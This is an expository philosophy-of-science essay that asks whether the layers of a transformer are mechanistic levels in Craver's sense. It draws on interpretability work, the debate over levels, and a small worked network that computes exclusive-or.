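# Mechanistic levels and architectural layers in neural networks

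## What are the parts of a neural network, and what is a mechanism?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers arrange these steps in layers, which run one after another, each taking in what earlier layers have produced. When philosophers of science explain how a complex system produces a behaviour, they describe the mechanism in levels, where the things at a lower level are working parts of the thing above them. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks have borrowed the philosophers' vocabulary while still talking about layers. Layers and levels are easy to confuse because both suggest a stack. Whether a layer is a level depends on what parts a network has and on what makes something a mechanism.

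### The network

The basic part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Programmers choose how many layers the network has, how many neurons are in each layer and which neurons connect to which. Training automatically adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and each forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, produces a new set of activations.

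Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, this list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and every earlier one, then combines information from them in those proportions. The MLP, a small network of ordinary neurons, processes each token's vector separately. Some writers, including Elhage and colleagues, count the heads and the MLP as two layers. Meng,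 Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, count them as one, and by that definition OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers.

For the vector h at a single token, Meng and colleagues give this update rule:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. The heads compute a(l) from the previous layer's output vectors at this token and all earlier ones. The MLP computes m(l) from h(l−1) + a(l), so it runs after attention, although some models run the two in parallel.

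The plus signs are the important part. In a plain network each layer's output replaces its input, and whatever a layer fails to pass on is gone. A transformer layer adds to the vector instead, and the rule unrolls into one long sum:

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where h(0) is the token's initial vector and L is the number of layers. The name for this running vector is the residual stream. Because nothing overwrites it, a layer can use the output of any earlier layer and not just its neighbour's: layer 20 can pick up what layer 3 added even if the sixteen layers in between ignore it. Elhage and colleagues measure such a link by multiplying the weights through which the earlier layer adds to the stream by the weights through which the later one reads from it, and they call the product "virtual weights". Information stays in the stream until some layer cancels it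 by adding its negative, and they saw hints that certain neurons and heads do exactly that. There is even a path that skips every layer. A transformer with no layers at all, which converts a token to a vector and the vector straight to a prediction, can still learn which token tends to follow which (after "Barack", "Obama"), and the same term turns up in the equations of every deeper model.

An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already contributed to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Because the neurons have to share those dimensions, there is little reason to expect each entry in the vector to stand for one thing.

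Some recent models have moved away from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes several parallel streams with learned matrices that mix them between layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes another variant, Attention Residuals, in which each layer takes in a weighted mixture of the earlier layers' outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version of it. In both designs a layer still draws on far more than the layer just before it, but the earlier outputs no longer each count once and equally. Most techniques for studying a network's insides assume a single stream and, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), do not carry over directly.

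Those techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks do what they do. The name is recent, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the work itself back to studies of small networks in the 1980s. Four of its terms are indispensable, and Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, explain them all:

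- A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers take to stand for some property, such as a curved edge or a plural noun. The property is the feature's content. A network can hold more features than it has neurons, in which case one neuron takes part in several.
- A circuit is a set of heads, neurons or features, together with the connections between them, that carries out a particular task.
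- Ablation means disabling some part of the network and measuring how the output changes.
- Patching means replacing an activation with one from a run on a different input. Millière and Buckner's example takes an activation from a run on "The capital of France is", inserts it into a run on "The capital of Germany is", and checks whether the answer moves from Berlin to Paris.

### The mechanism

Philosophers use "mechanism" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, where it means clockwork or something like it. Drawing on cases in neurobiology and molecular biology, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, and activities are what those things do to bring about change. For example, when one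 nerve cell signals to another, the first releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second, altering its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Their organization also matters, because the cells must be close enough together for diffusion to work. An account of a mechanism is incomplete if it draws an arrow from one stage to the next but cannot specify the activity the arrow represents.

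Later philosophers proposed many other definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many have settled on a minimal one associated with Stuart Glennan, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised in a way that makes them responsible for that phenomenon. This definition drops the requirement of regularity, so a mechanism may work only once, and it need not serve a purpose. The definition fits neural networks fairly easily. An attention head is a part, copying information from an earlier token is an activity, and the weights determine how the activities are organised.

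In this vocabulary, a phenomenon is the behaviour or capacity of a whole that we want to explain, such as a language model's capacity to complete a phrase that occurred earlier in the text. The choice of phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. An attention head that helps complete the phrase is a component of this mechanism, while a head that contributes nothing to it is not, though it may well belong to the mechanism for another phenomenon. Neurons, heads and layers are architectural units, meaning parts named in the network's design, and we can't tell from the design alone which of them are components of a given mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that components may also be spread out in ways that conflict with our intuitions about where one object ends and the next begins.

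The word "organised" rules out mere aggregates. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses however they are arranged, with a mantel clock, whose parts cannot be swapped around. The residual stream is also a sum, and adding its terms in any order gives the same vector, but the terms are not independent. The contribution m(7) depends partly on what layers 1 to 6 add to the stream, so running the layers in a different order changes the terms themselves, if only a little.

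In 1984, Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of explanation that appeal to mechanisms. An etiological explanation gives a phenomenon's causal history, while a constitutive explanation describes what the phenomenon consists in. When a heated balloon expands, the etiological explanation is that its temperature rose, and the constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside now move faster and strike the skin harder. For memory, an etiological explanation would describe how children develop the ability to recall episodes from their lives, and a constitutive explanation would describe how the parts of human memory work together to encode such episodes.

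For a language model, the first sort of question might be what in the training data, and what sequence of weight changes, gave the model its capacity to complete repeated phrases. But causal histories can also be very short. If a model has just answered "Paris", we can trace that answer back through layer 20 and layer 3 to the words of the prompt, all within one forward pass, because what an earlier layer does is among the causes of what later layers do. How the model is able to recall capitals at all is a different question, and answering it requires identifying the parts that give the model this capacity and how they are organised. But their organisation includes the order in which they act, so the same facts about which layer feeds which will appear in both answers.

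### Taking mechanisms to AI

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue for applying this account to trained networks. In their view, the field of explainable AI pursues a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers match methods to situations. One method shows which parts of an input influenced a decision, and another shows what change to the input would have reversed it. Such explanations can serve their purpose well, but Kästner and Crook argue that no number of them adds up to an understanding of how the system works as a whole.

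They propose to study a sufficiently complex network as biologists study an organism. Researchers would break a capacity down into sub-functions, look for the parts that perform them, intervene on those parts, and where possible rebuild the system to see whether it behaves the same. They are looking for the organisation that training has produced, which they explicitly distinguish from the architecture that programmers specified. Its components need not be neurons or layers.

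Researchers can already inspect every weight in a neural network, but they still need to identify its parts and mechanisms to explain its behavior. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write out a whole language model as a single function, correct in every detail, and still be unable to say why it behaves as it does in a given context.

Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and his colleagues found it by working backwards from neurons that respond to curves to the neurons that feed them. It spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, but they could describe what it does in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into lines and rough curves, and these combine into curves. They tested the neurons on synthetic images to check that the neurons didn't respond only to particular curved objects. Then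 one of the team followed the description to set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. This last test is the most impressive, because a wrong description of the circuit would probably have failed it.

Kästner and Crook argue that if researchers know how a system's components work together, they can predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations and intervene on it precisely, which would make the system safer and give people better grounds for trusting it. Their example of prediction is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP would label an apple a phone if someone stuck a paper sign reading "phone" on it. Researchers could make sense of this behaviour once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. Kästner and Crook also expect knowledge of how components work together to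 help scientists who use networks as models of proteins or brains.

Still, the curve circuit belongs to the early layers of one image classifier, and explaining it falls far short of explaining a whole system. Kästner and Crook admit that the work is slow and expensive. They argue that decomposability is a matter of degree and that only trying will show how far it goes, in reply to the objection that networks may not divide into parts with distinct functions. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, makes a similar argument using both language and image models, and hopes that the search for mechanisms will uncover elements that the usual explanation methods miss. He counts neurons, circuits and patterns of activation among the candidate components, as well as layers. By late 2026, finding candidates was no longer the main difficulty. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026),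 in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, see attention shifting to how such findings support a claim about a mechanism.

Diagrams complicate claims of that kind because "up" can mean different things in them. Craver's diagram of a mechanism shows the whole system and its behaviour above its parts and their activities. Kästner and Crook draw a trained AI system in the same way, with a large circle for its behaviour, smaller circles below for its components, and still smaller ones for their components. Diagrams of transformers are often vertical too, with the tokens at the bottom, the layers in the middle and the prediction at the top. Moving up Craver's diagram leads from a part to the whole that contains it, whereas moving up a transformer diagram leads from an earlier stage to a later one, so layer 20 does not contain layer 3.

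Everyday terms such as "high-level" add to the confusion. Kästner and Crook use it for the CLIP neurons that respond to both pictures and words, apparently because these neurons respond to something abstract, yet the neurons would sit well below the top of their own diagram. A drawing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two orderings, showing the process from input to output along one direction and parts and wholes along another. In such a drawing, a transformer's layers follow one another along the first direction, which leaves open whether any layer is also above or below another along the second.

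## What puts one thing at a lower mechanistic level than another?

Saying what puts one thing at a lower mechanistic level than another is harder than drawing layers and levels as separate directions, because people rank things in "levels" for many reasons. The leading answer comes from Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience who co-wrote *Thinking about Mechanisms*. Even philosophers who want to abolish levels tend to treat his account as the one they have to refute.

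### Three questions

In *Levels* (2015), Craver asks three questions about any use of the word "level": what kinds of item are being ranked, what relation makes one item higher or lower than another, and what, if anything, puts two items on the same level. In an American high school, the items are students, the relation is seniority, and juniors are on the same level because they are all in their third year. Size levels rank objects from small to large, so puffins and porcupines are at roughly the same level. Levels of control rank officers and soldiers by who commands whom, and levels of processing rank stages by their position in a flow of information.

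Different kinds of rankings are easy to confuse when they look alike. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six levels, which were societies, organisms, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles. The things at each level were parts of the things at the level above, and each level had its own science with its own theories, so the rankings of parts, sciences and theories all matched. Biology textbooks still present a similar picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) lists a dozen typical levels, from the atomic to the biosphere.

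Craver thinks the three rankings do not match. Neuroscientists study ions, cells, brain regions and whole animals, so their science does not belong to a single level. Anatomists and electrophysiologists both study cells, but anatomists divide a cell into organelles and other visible structures, while electrophysiologists describe its parts in terms of membranes and voltages. He concludes that "level" has many legitimate uses and that an argument that is sound for one use may fail for another. He wants to defend a narrower use than most.

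### The definition

Let ψ-ing (psi-ing) be what a whole, S, does, and φ-ing (phi-ing) be what a part, X, does. According to Craver, X's φ-ing is at a lower level than S's ψ-ing if and only if X's φ-ing is a relevant spatiotemporal part of S's ψ-ing. X's φ-ing is then a component in S's ψ-ing.

The items ranked are activities, or things engaged in them, rather than objects considered apart from what they do. People explain how an elephant circulates its blood, not the elephant itself, and the pumping of its heart is a component of that circulation. Some components therefore don't look like objects. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, consists of part of the first cell, part of the second and the gap between them. It is neither a cell nor part of one, and it counts as a single thing only because of what those pieces do together.

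"Spatiotemporal" means that X takes up some of the space S occupies and that X's activity takes up some of the time of S's. The requirement that a part be "relevant" excludes most candidates, because a relevant part must contribute to what the whole is doing. One could slice a dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections, and each slice would be a spatial part, but no biologist would explain anything the dog does by listing them. Craver's working test for relevance, borrowed from the theory of causation, is that the part is not enough by itself but is necessary within some collection of parts that together are enough. In a torch, for example, the battery alone lights nothing, but the battery, bulb and switch together do, and the other two fail without the battery. Another torch might work from a hand crank, so that collection is not the only one possible. How to establish relevance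 by experiment is a separate, contested question, and Kistler (2025) weighs rival proposals in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*.

Relevance also separates levels from mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes. In classical mereology every object is part of itself, which would put everything at a lower level than itself. Any two objects also make up a further object, so a baseball team's pitchers and the scattered remains of an old car form a whole, even though that whole does nothing. Craver imagines someone remodelling the cells of a hippocampus, a region of the brain, into a bust of the Dalai Lama. A neuroscientist would distinguish the bust from the hippocampus, but classical mereology treats them as identical because they have the same parts.

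Another question is whether the relation between parts and wholes is transitive, meaning that a part of a part is also a part of the whole. Eric is part of the champion pool team and his hair is part of Eric, but his hair is not part of the team. Craver answers that this example switches topics between its two steps. If we start from an activity, the team's victory, then Eric's shot contributed to it, and so did the contraction of his arm muscles that helped produce the shot, but his hair did not. If relevance to the top-level activity decides what counts as a part at every step, the relation is transitive, at least in many contexts.

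### From the maze to the receptor

Craver's usual example is spatial memory. At the top level, an animal learns to run efficiently through a maze. One component of that learning is the activity of the hippocampus, which forms a kind of map of the maze. It can form this map partly because the synapses between its pyramidal cells, a type of nerve cell, undergo long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in strength after a burst of stimulation. LTP depends on NMDA receptors, molecules that open a channel in the cell's membrane. The explanation could continue down to the chemistry of the receptor.

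The answer at each level becomes the thing to explain at the next level down. The list also follows only one path, leaving out the other components of maze learning and the other functions of the hippocampus.

For this reason Craver calls levels local. They exist only relative to a phenomenon at the top, so they can't be taken from a general list drawn up in advance. The hippocampus is neither above nor below the filtering units of the kidney, because neither contributes to what the other does. People return to the layer-cake picture of levels when they move from particular things to kinds of thing. "This pyramidal cell is at a lower level than this hippocampus" is true only relative to those activities of the hippocampus to which the cell contributes. "Pyramidal cells are at a lower level than hippocampi" is wrong, since there are pyramidal cells elsewhere in the brain. "Cells are at a lower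 level than organs" is worse, because it would put the cells of the hippocampus below the kidney. Likewise, an attention head is at a lower level only relative to those capacities of a model to which it contributes.

This definition handles "the same level" poorly. Craver offers only a necessary condition: two activities are at the same level only if they are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component in the other. Lindley Darden, Craver's co-author on *Thinking about Mechanisms*, noticed that if we treat this condition as sufficient, one thing can be at the same level as two things that are at different levels from each other. Suppose the visual cortex also contributes to maze learning. It is then at the same level as the hippocampus, because neither is a component in the other. For the same reason, it is at the same level as an NMDA receptor in the hippocampus. But the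 receptor is at a lower level than the hippocampus.

Craver accepts this. His account does not rely on sameness of level, so Darden's case is a problem only for accounts that do. The mathematics supports him, because a relation that is transitive and never holds between a thing and itself is a strict partial order, and in such an order "neither is below the other" need not be transitive. In a family tree ordered by descent, for example, a woman ranks below her grandmother, though neither is ranked against a stranger.

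Size never increases down a strand, because a part can't be bigger than the whole that contains it. This ordering is a by-product of the definition, which doesn't limit how much two components of the same whole can differ in size.

### Sums

The parts of an aggregate, such as a sandpile, also contribute to the whole, and Craver groups both aggregates and mechanisms under "levels of organization". For example, the current through a channel in a cell membrane is the sum of the charges carried by individual ions. Each ion is a relevant part of the current, and so is at a lower level in the broad sense, but the current is not a mechanism made of ions.

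The tests for an aggregate come from William Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity* (1997). There are four, and a sandpile's mass passes them all:

- Swap some parts for others of the same sort, or rearrange them, and the property of the whole stays the same.
- Add or remove parts, and the property changes only in amount.
- Divide the whole and put it back together, and the property survives.
- The parts neither help nor hinder one another, so their contributions simply add up.

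The mass of the hippocampus passes the tests for aggregativity, but its capacity for memory fails them, because reshaping the tissue into a bust would
preserve its weight and destroy its memory. A property can also pass some of the tests and fail others, or pass under one way of dividing the system into parts and fail under another, and Wimsatt recommends using the tests to choose between divisions. Craver describes a spectrum, with most biological mechanisms containing a mixture. Ions crossing a membrane are close to the aggregate end, and the cells that build up a map of a maze are close to the opposite end.

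Craver grants that mechanisms have "emergent" properties, but he means only that these properties fail the tests. For example, two toothpicks, one laid across the other, can work as a catapult, which neither can do alone, and he sees nothing mysterious in this. He doubts that it would make sense to call a property higher-level if the parts and their organisation could not explain it even in principle, since a whole ranks above its parts precisely because they explain what it does.

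### Why a whole does not cause its parts

Craver argues that causes do not work up or down between levels of mechanisms, though people often speak as if they do, as when they say that a decision acts on the brain cells involved in it. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis's condition that a cause and its effect must be distinct events, meaning that they are not identical and do not overlap. Speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half, because speaking the first half is part of speaking the whole. Likewise, the induction of long-term potentiation (LTP) cannot cause NMDA receptors to open, because their opening is part of the induction.

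Craver argues that an ambiguity makes the upward direction of causation sound more natural, as when we say that spark plugs make an engine run. "LTP" can mean a product, the strengthened synapse, or the whole process that starts with a burst of stimulation and ends with the strengthened synapse. Opening the receptors causes the product but is part of the process. An experimenter who skipped the burst and opened the receptors directly would strengthen the synapse, but the receiving cell would not be excited in the usual way, and its voltage would not change as a result. The experimenter would have caused at most the second half of the process.

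He allows for a complication in a footnote. If the experimenter lets the process start normally and then boosts the receptors partway through, so that the synapse ends up stronger than it would have been, the intervention does seem to change how the whole responds to its input. Ablation and patching usually work like this, since they change something partway through a forward pass that began normally.

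The ban on causation between levels applies to levels of mechanisms, so if one event causes another, neither is at a lower mechanistic level than the other. The ban does not apply to most other kinds of level. Causes can cross levels of size, as when a five-millimetre louse attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale, and levels of control consist almost entirely of causes running from the top down.

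Defenders and critics of levels mostly agree that a whole and its parts do not interact causally. Amin disagrees in *The Philosopher's Error* (2024), arguing that a whole may causally constrain its parts as well as being made of them. If that is right, finding that one thing causes another would no longer be enough to show that the two are not at different levels. But we would still need to specify which event does the constraining, and if that event includes the part's own activity, Lewis's condition still applies.

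### A chain with two ends

Describing long-term potentiation as a process with a beginning and an end suggested a better way to draw mechanisms. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich gave up Craver's diagram of a whole above its parts because they thought it was misleading. Its crisp outlines suggest that every mechanism belongs to a well-bounded object. Riverbank erosion and the scattering of light that makes the sky blue both have mechanisms, but neither is the activity of an object. The diagram also mixes parts in space with stages in time, so its two-way arrows between components, read literally, run both forwards and backwards in time.

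In the new drawing, ψ-ing is a process that starts with an input and finishes with an output:

ψ(in) → X₁'s φ₁-ing → X₂'s φ₂-ing → … → Xₙ's φₙ-ing → ψ(out)

Craver and colleagues use the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. The touch is the input and the backward movement is the output. In between, touch-sensitive neurons turn the pressure into an electrical signal, other neurons pass it on, and motor neurons make the muscles contract. The mechanism is what lies on the causal path from the touch to the movement, so Craver and colleagues equate being relevant to a phenomenon with being causally between its input and its output.

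Craver and colleagues insist that the process has levels even though the drawing of it is flat. The whole process of backing away is at a higher level than each activity in the chain, because each activity is a relevant part of it. The touch and the backward movement bound the mechanism but lie outside it, so they are neither higher nor lower than it. Activities later in the chain are not at a higher level than earlier ones. The touch neurons cause the motor neurons to fire, but both are one level below the worm's response. The firing of a single neuron is itself a process in which ions cross the membrane, and those ions are at a still lower level.

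Describing a mechanism as a single chain of stages from input to output is a simplification, as its proponents admit. Real inputs and outputs involve many things at once, and the stages between them tend to overlap. One component may act several times, as a heart does in circulating blood, and feedback has to be unrolled into a sequence. These complications pose little difficulty for neural networks, because designers already draw them with an input, an output and an order of operations in between.

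The chain also makes it easier to translate loose statements that causes cross levels. Craver and colleagues follow an earlier proposal by Craver and William Bechtel, who split each such statement into a causal claim and a constitutive one. For example, the statement that the worm's response opened an ion channel in a motor neuron becomes the claim that events earlier in the chain caused the neuron to fire, and the claim that the channel's opening was part of that firing.

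### The case against levels

Markus Eronen would rather do without levels. In *Levels of Organization* (2015), he calls Craver's account probably the most coherent one available, but argues that it fails to deliver levels. His first objection concerns spatial memory, which Craver (2007) divided into four levels, including one for cells and one for molecules. NMDA receptors in two different kinds of neuron are components in two different submechanisms, so Craver's definition produces a branching structure with many molecular levels and many cellular ones, and no single level contains all the receptors.

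Eronen also doubts that scientists think in such levels. He searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* and found the phrase "cellular level" in 572 of roughly 16,500 articles, less than 3.5 percent. This is weak evidence, because neuroscientists can explain a cell by its parts without using the word "level", and he agrees that they constantly do so.

Eronen's main argument is a dilemma about "the same level". In the 2007 book, two things seemed to be at the same level if they were in the same mechanism and neither was a component of the other. If "component" includes the components of components, Darden's problem follows and nearly everything in a mechanism is at the same level as nearly everything else, which Eronen finds absurd. If only direct components count, those that are not components of any other component, then things of the same type can fail to be at the same level. The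 retina's two main kinds of light-sensitive cell, rods and cones, contain the same type of sodium channel, doing the same job, but these channels can never be at the same level because they are direct components of different cells. Things that interact causally may also fail to be at the same level, although Craver and Bechtel had treated causes within a level as the unproblematic kind.

Eronen's remedy is to use two familiar notions, composition (what is part of what) and scale (how big or how fast things are). When a rod cell acts, it affects both the next cell along and molecules of glutamate, a chemical messenger. The glutamate is much smaller than the next cell but isn't part of it, so the two differ in scale, although the difference in kind between the two effects tempts philosophers to put the glutamate at a lower level. Composition often doesn't match scale, since oxygen molecules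 can be direct components of things as different in size as a steel furnace, the atmosphere and respiration in a cell. Eronen's earlier *No Levels, No Problems* (2013) had already recommended the same two notions for explaining away apparent causation from wholes to parts.

Angela Potochnik argues in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* (2021) that we expect levels at least to let us compare different things, and that composition can't do this. An elephant and a particle of waste may both be parts of one ecosystem, while another particle of waste is inside the elephant. If the parts of a whole are all one level below it, the two particles are at different levels, and a sodium ion can change level when an animal drinks it. We could try to prevent this by requiring wholes at one level to have the same kinds of parts, but many multicellular organisms have no organs, so there would be no organ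 level. Defining levels by mechanisms instead has the same problem, because it also shows which things are nested inside others without showing how the levels in one nest match those in another.

Potochnik suspects that the word "level" does real damage. Her example is Herbert Simon, whose famous 1962 article explained biological levels by the way evolution had assembled complex organisms out of simpler ones. That might justify separate levels for single cells and multicellular organisms, but Simon also counted tissues, organs and organ systems, which belong to an ordering based on how an embryo develops. She argues that scientists and philosophers have regularly stretched evolutionary levels in this way. In a conference talk, *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* (2022), she proposed dropping the word except in a few narrow cases, such as the levels of a building. She offered no single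 substitute because, in her view, no one concept could serve all the purposes for which "level" has been used.

### How much of Craver's account survives

Eronen reports in a footnote that Craver no longer thought a criterion for "the same level" was necessary, and by 2015 Craver had also dropped the sufficient condition. Eronen replies that if things can be at different levels but never at the same one, these are hardly levels. That is a fair point about the ordinary word, since everyone on the third floor of a building is on the same level. But it doesn't undermine the relation, because one thing can be lower than another even if nothing determines what else is at its level, and explaining how a whole does something requires only that ordering.

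Eronen's proposal to use composition and scale also does little to undermine Craver's definition, which never mentioned scale. Eronen means mechanistic composition, the relation between a mechanism and its working parts, which Craver calls a difference of level. Eronen even accepts the word "level" for a set of direct components, provided it implies nothing more, so the two disagree mainly about terminology.

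Craver still defends the word "level". He thinks a campaign to abolish it would have about as much success as one against metaphors of weight. In *Defending Levels* (2022), a talk at the same conference as Potochnik's, he called abolition an over-reaction to a real problem and again offered the three questions as a way to find out which sense someone has in mind. He defends a "principled pluralism" in which each sense has its own use, and he warns against conflating them. He was less sure about one sense, which groups scientific work by the size of the things studied.

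Craver returned to the subject in 2025 with an article in *Synthese*, which his list of publications gives as "Defending levels by trading waves for trees". Wimsatt had drawn levels as both trees and waves in 1976. The tree's branches follow composition, dividing wherever different kinds of whole have different kinds of parts. The waves run along a scale of size, with a peak wherever things of that size behave especially regularly. Craver pointed out in 2015 that the two drawings don't match, since large animals are not made of small ones. The tree fits his definition of levels. Most of what Eronen and Potochnik object to belongs to the waves, which have levels that run across the whole of nature and place things on the same level because they are of a similar size or kind.

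Potochnik's worry about misuse is harder to set aside, because a good definition does not stop people from using a bad one, and Craver's three questions help only if people ask them. This mistake is especially easy to make with neural networks, because their layers are stacked and "high-level" is used loosely.

A different objection does apply to the local, part-whole notion. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* challenges Craver's view that a part's function depends partly on the investigator's perspective. It argues that the levels in a mechanism depend on functions, so they must depend on perspective too, and Craver cannot also hold that the hierarchy exists independently of perspective. In *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, Dewhurst and Isaac (2021) see a related tension between picking out the parts that matter for some function and fitting all such parts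 into a hierarchy, because hierarchies can cut across one another.

Craver can accept much of this. He already says that parts appear as components only once someone has specified what the whole is doing. After that, whether a given part contributes is a question of fact, which investigators can get wrong. But he can't claim that a brain or a network has a single hierarchy that holds whichever phenomenon one starts with. Two researchers who start from different capacities of the same system may divide it into parts that overlap without either set fitting inside the other, and the definition provides no way to merge the results.

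## Are the layers of a network mechanistic levels?

By Craver's definition, no layer of a network is at a higher level than the layer before it. For layer 3 of a transformer to be at a lower level than layer 20, what layer 3 does would have to be part of what layer 20 does. But layer 3 finishes processing an input before layer 20 starts, so its activity can't be part of layer 20's. Layer 3 instead helps cause what layer 20 does, by adding something to the residual stream that layer 20 may use. Amin's claim that a whole can causally constrain its parts doesn't apply here, because neither layer is part of the other.

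### Levels of processing

Layers do fit another sense of "level". In a footnote to *Levels*, Craver describes levels of processing, which rank processing units, such as brain regions or computational modules, as upstream or downstream of one another in a flow of information. In his example of early vision, ignoring feedback, visual information passes from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and then to the primary visual cortex. Processing in the retina is the lowest, meaning the shallowest or earliest, and processing in the cortex is higher, meaning deeper or later. The retina is at a lower level of processing than the cortex but is not part of it. Craver adds that levels of organization are not earlier or later than one another.

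Researchers who study networks use the same vocabulary. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on finding circuits in image classifiers, define "upstream" as "in an earlier layer" and "downstream" as "in a later layer". Craver's three questions have different answers for layers and for mechanistic levels:

| Question | Layers | Mechanistic levels |
|---|---|---|
| What is being ranked? | Stages of processing | Activities of wholes and of their parts |
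| What makes one item higher than another? | It comes later and can take in what the other has produced | The other is a component in it |
| What puts two items on the same level? | They belong to the same stage | Nothing does; at most we can say that neither is a component in the other |

The last row implies that mechanistic levels leave most pairs of neurons unranked, whereas any two neurons in a network either share a layer or one comes earlier. For example, a neuron that helps a model with French grammar and one that helps it with arithmetic may have no ranking by mechanistic level, even if one is in layer 5 and the other in layer 50.

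### A network that computes exclusive-or

A network with three units is enough to show both orderings. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The network below computes it with two hidden units, h1 and h2, and an output unit, y. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

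y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1. The second is active only when both inputs are 1, in which case the output unit subtracts 2 from the count, giving 0.

All three units contribute to computing exclusive-or. Without h2, the network would only count the 1s in the input, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows. Without h1, it would give 0, 0, 0 and −2. If the output unit subtracted h2 once instead of twice, the network would give 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is ordinary "or". The process starts with the inputs and ends with the final value of y. The output unit's arithmetic happens in between, so it belongs to the mechanism. So although the output unit is one layer later than h1 and h2, all three are one level below the computation of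 exclusive-or.

To find a lower level, we have to look inside a unit. h1 adds x1 to x2 and then applies a threshold that turns a negative total into zero. Each of these operations is one level below h1's activity as a whole.

The addition is also a component in computing exclusive-or, two levels below the whole computation. The threshold in h1 is not a component, because two inputs that are each 0 or 1 never have a negative sum, and a programmer could delete the threshold without changing any entry in the table. It is relevant to h1's general capacity to turn any sum into a number that isn't negative, but not to computing exclusive-or. The threshold in h2 is needed, because without it h2 would be −1 when both inputs are 0, and the network would output 2.

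The number of layers and the number of levels can also vary independently. Suppose a programmer inserts a layer of two units that copy the values of h1 and h2. The network now has an extra layer, and the copying units are two more components of the mechanism that computes exclusive-or, but there is no extra level. Someone who breaks the addition inside h1 into operations on binary digits goes down a level without adding a layer.

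### Computations inside longer computations

There is a way of cutting up a network that does seem to turn its layers into a hierarchy. Let f(n) be what layer n does, and let C(n) be the whole computation from the input through layer n. Then

C(n+1) = f(n+1) ∘ C(n)

where the circle means that the function on the right runs first. C(n) takes up part of the time of C(n+1) and contributes to its result, so by Craver's definition it is at a lower level. C(1) is inside C(2), which is inside C(3), and so on up to the complete forward pass, with one rank for every layer.

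This nest is real, but it ranks stretches of the network that all begin at the input. Layer n+1 is the single stage f(n+1), and C(n) is not part of that stage. In the exclusive-or network, C(1) is the computation of h1 and h2 from the inputs, and C(2) is the computation of y from the inputs. C(1) is at a lower level than C(2). The output unit's own step, subtracting twice h2 from h1, is also at a lower level than C(2), but neither it nor C(1) contains the other. Likewise, in Lewis's example, speaking the first half of a sentence is part of speaking the whole sentence but not part of speaking the second half.

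We could equally well build a nest from stretches that all end at the output. The computation from layer 20 to the output is part of the computation from layer 3 to the output. If such nests ranked layers, layer 20 would rank below layer 3 in this one, the reverse of their order in the other nest. GPT-3, with 96 layers, has 96 × 97 / 2 = 4,656 unbroken stretches of one or more layers. If we order these stretches by which contains which, the complete forward pass is at the top, the single layers are at the bottom, and no single layer is above another.

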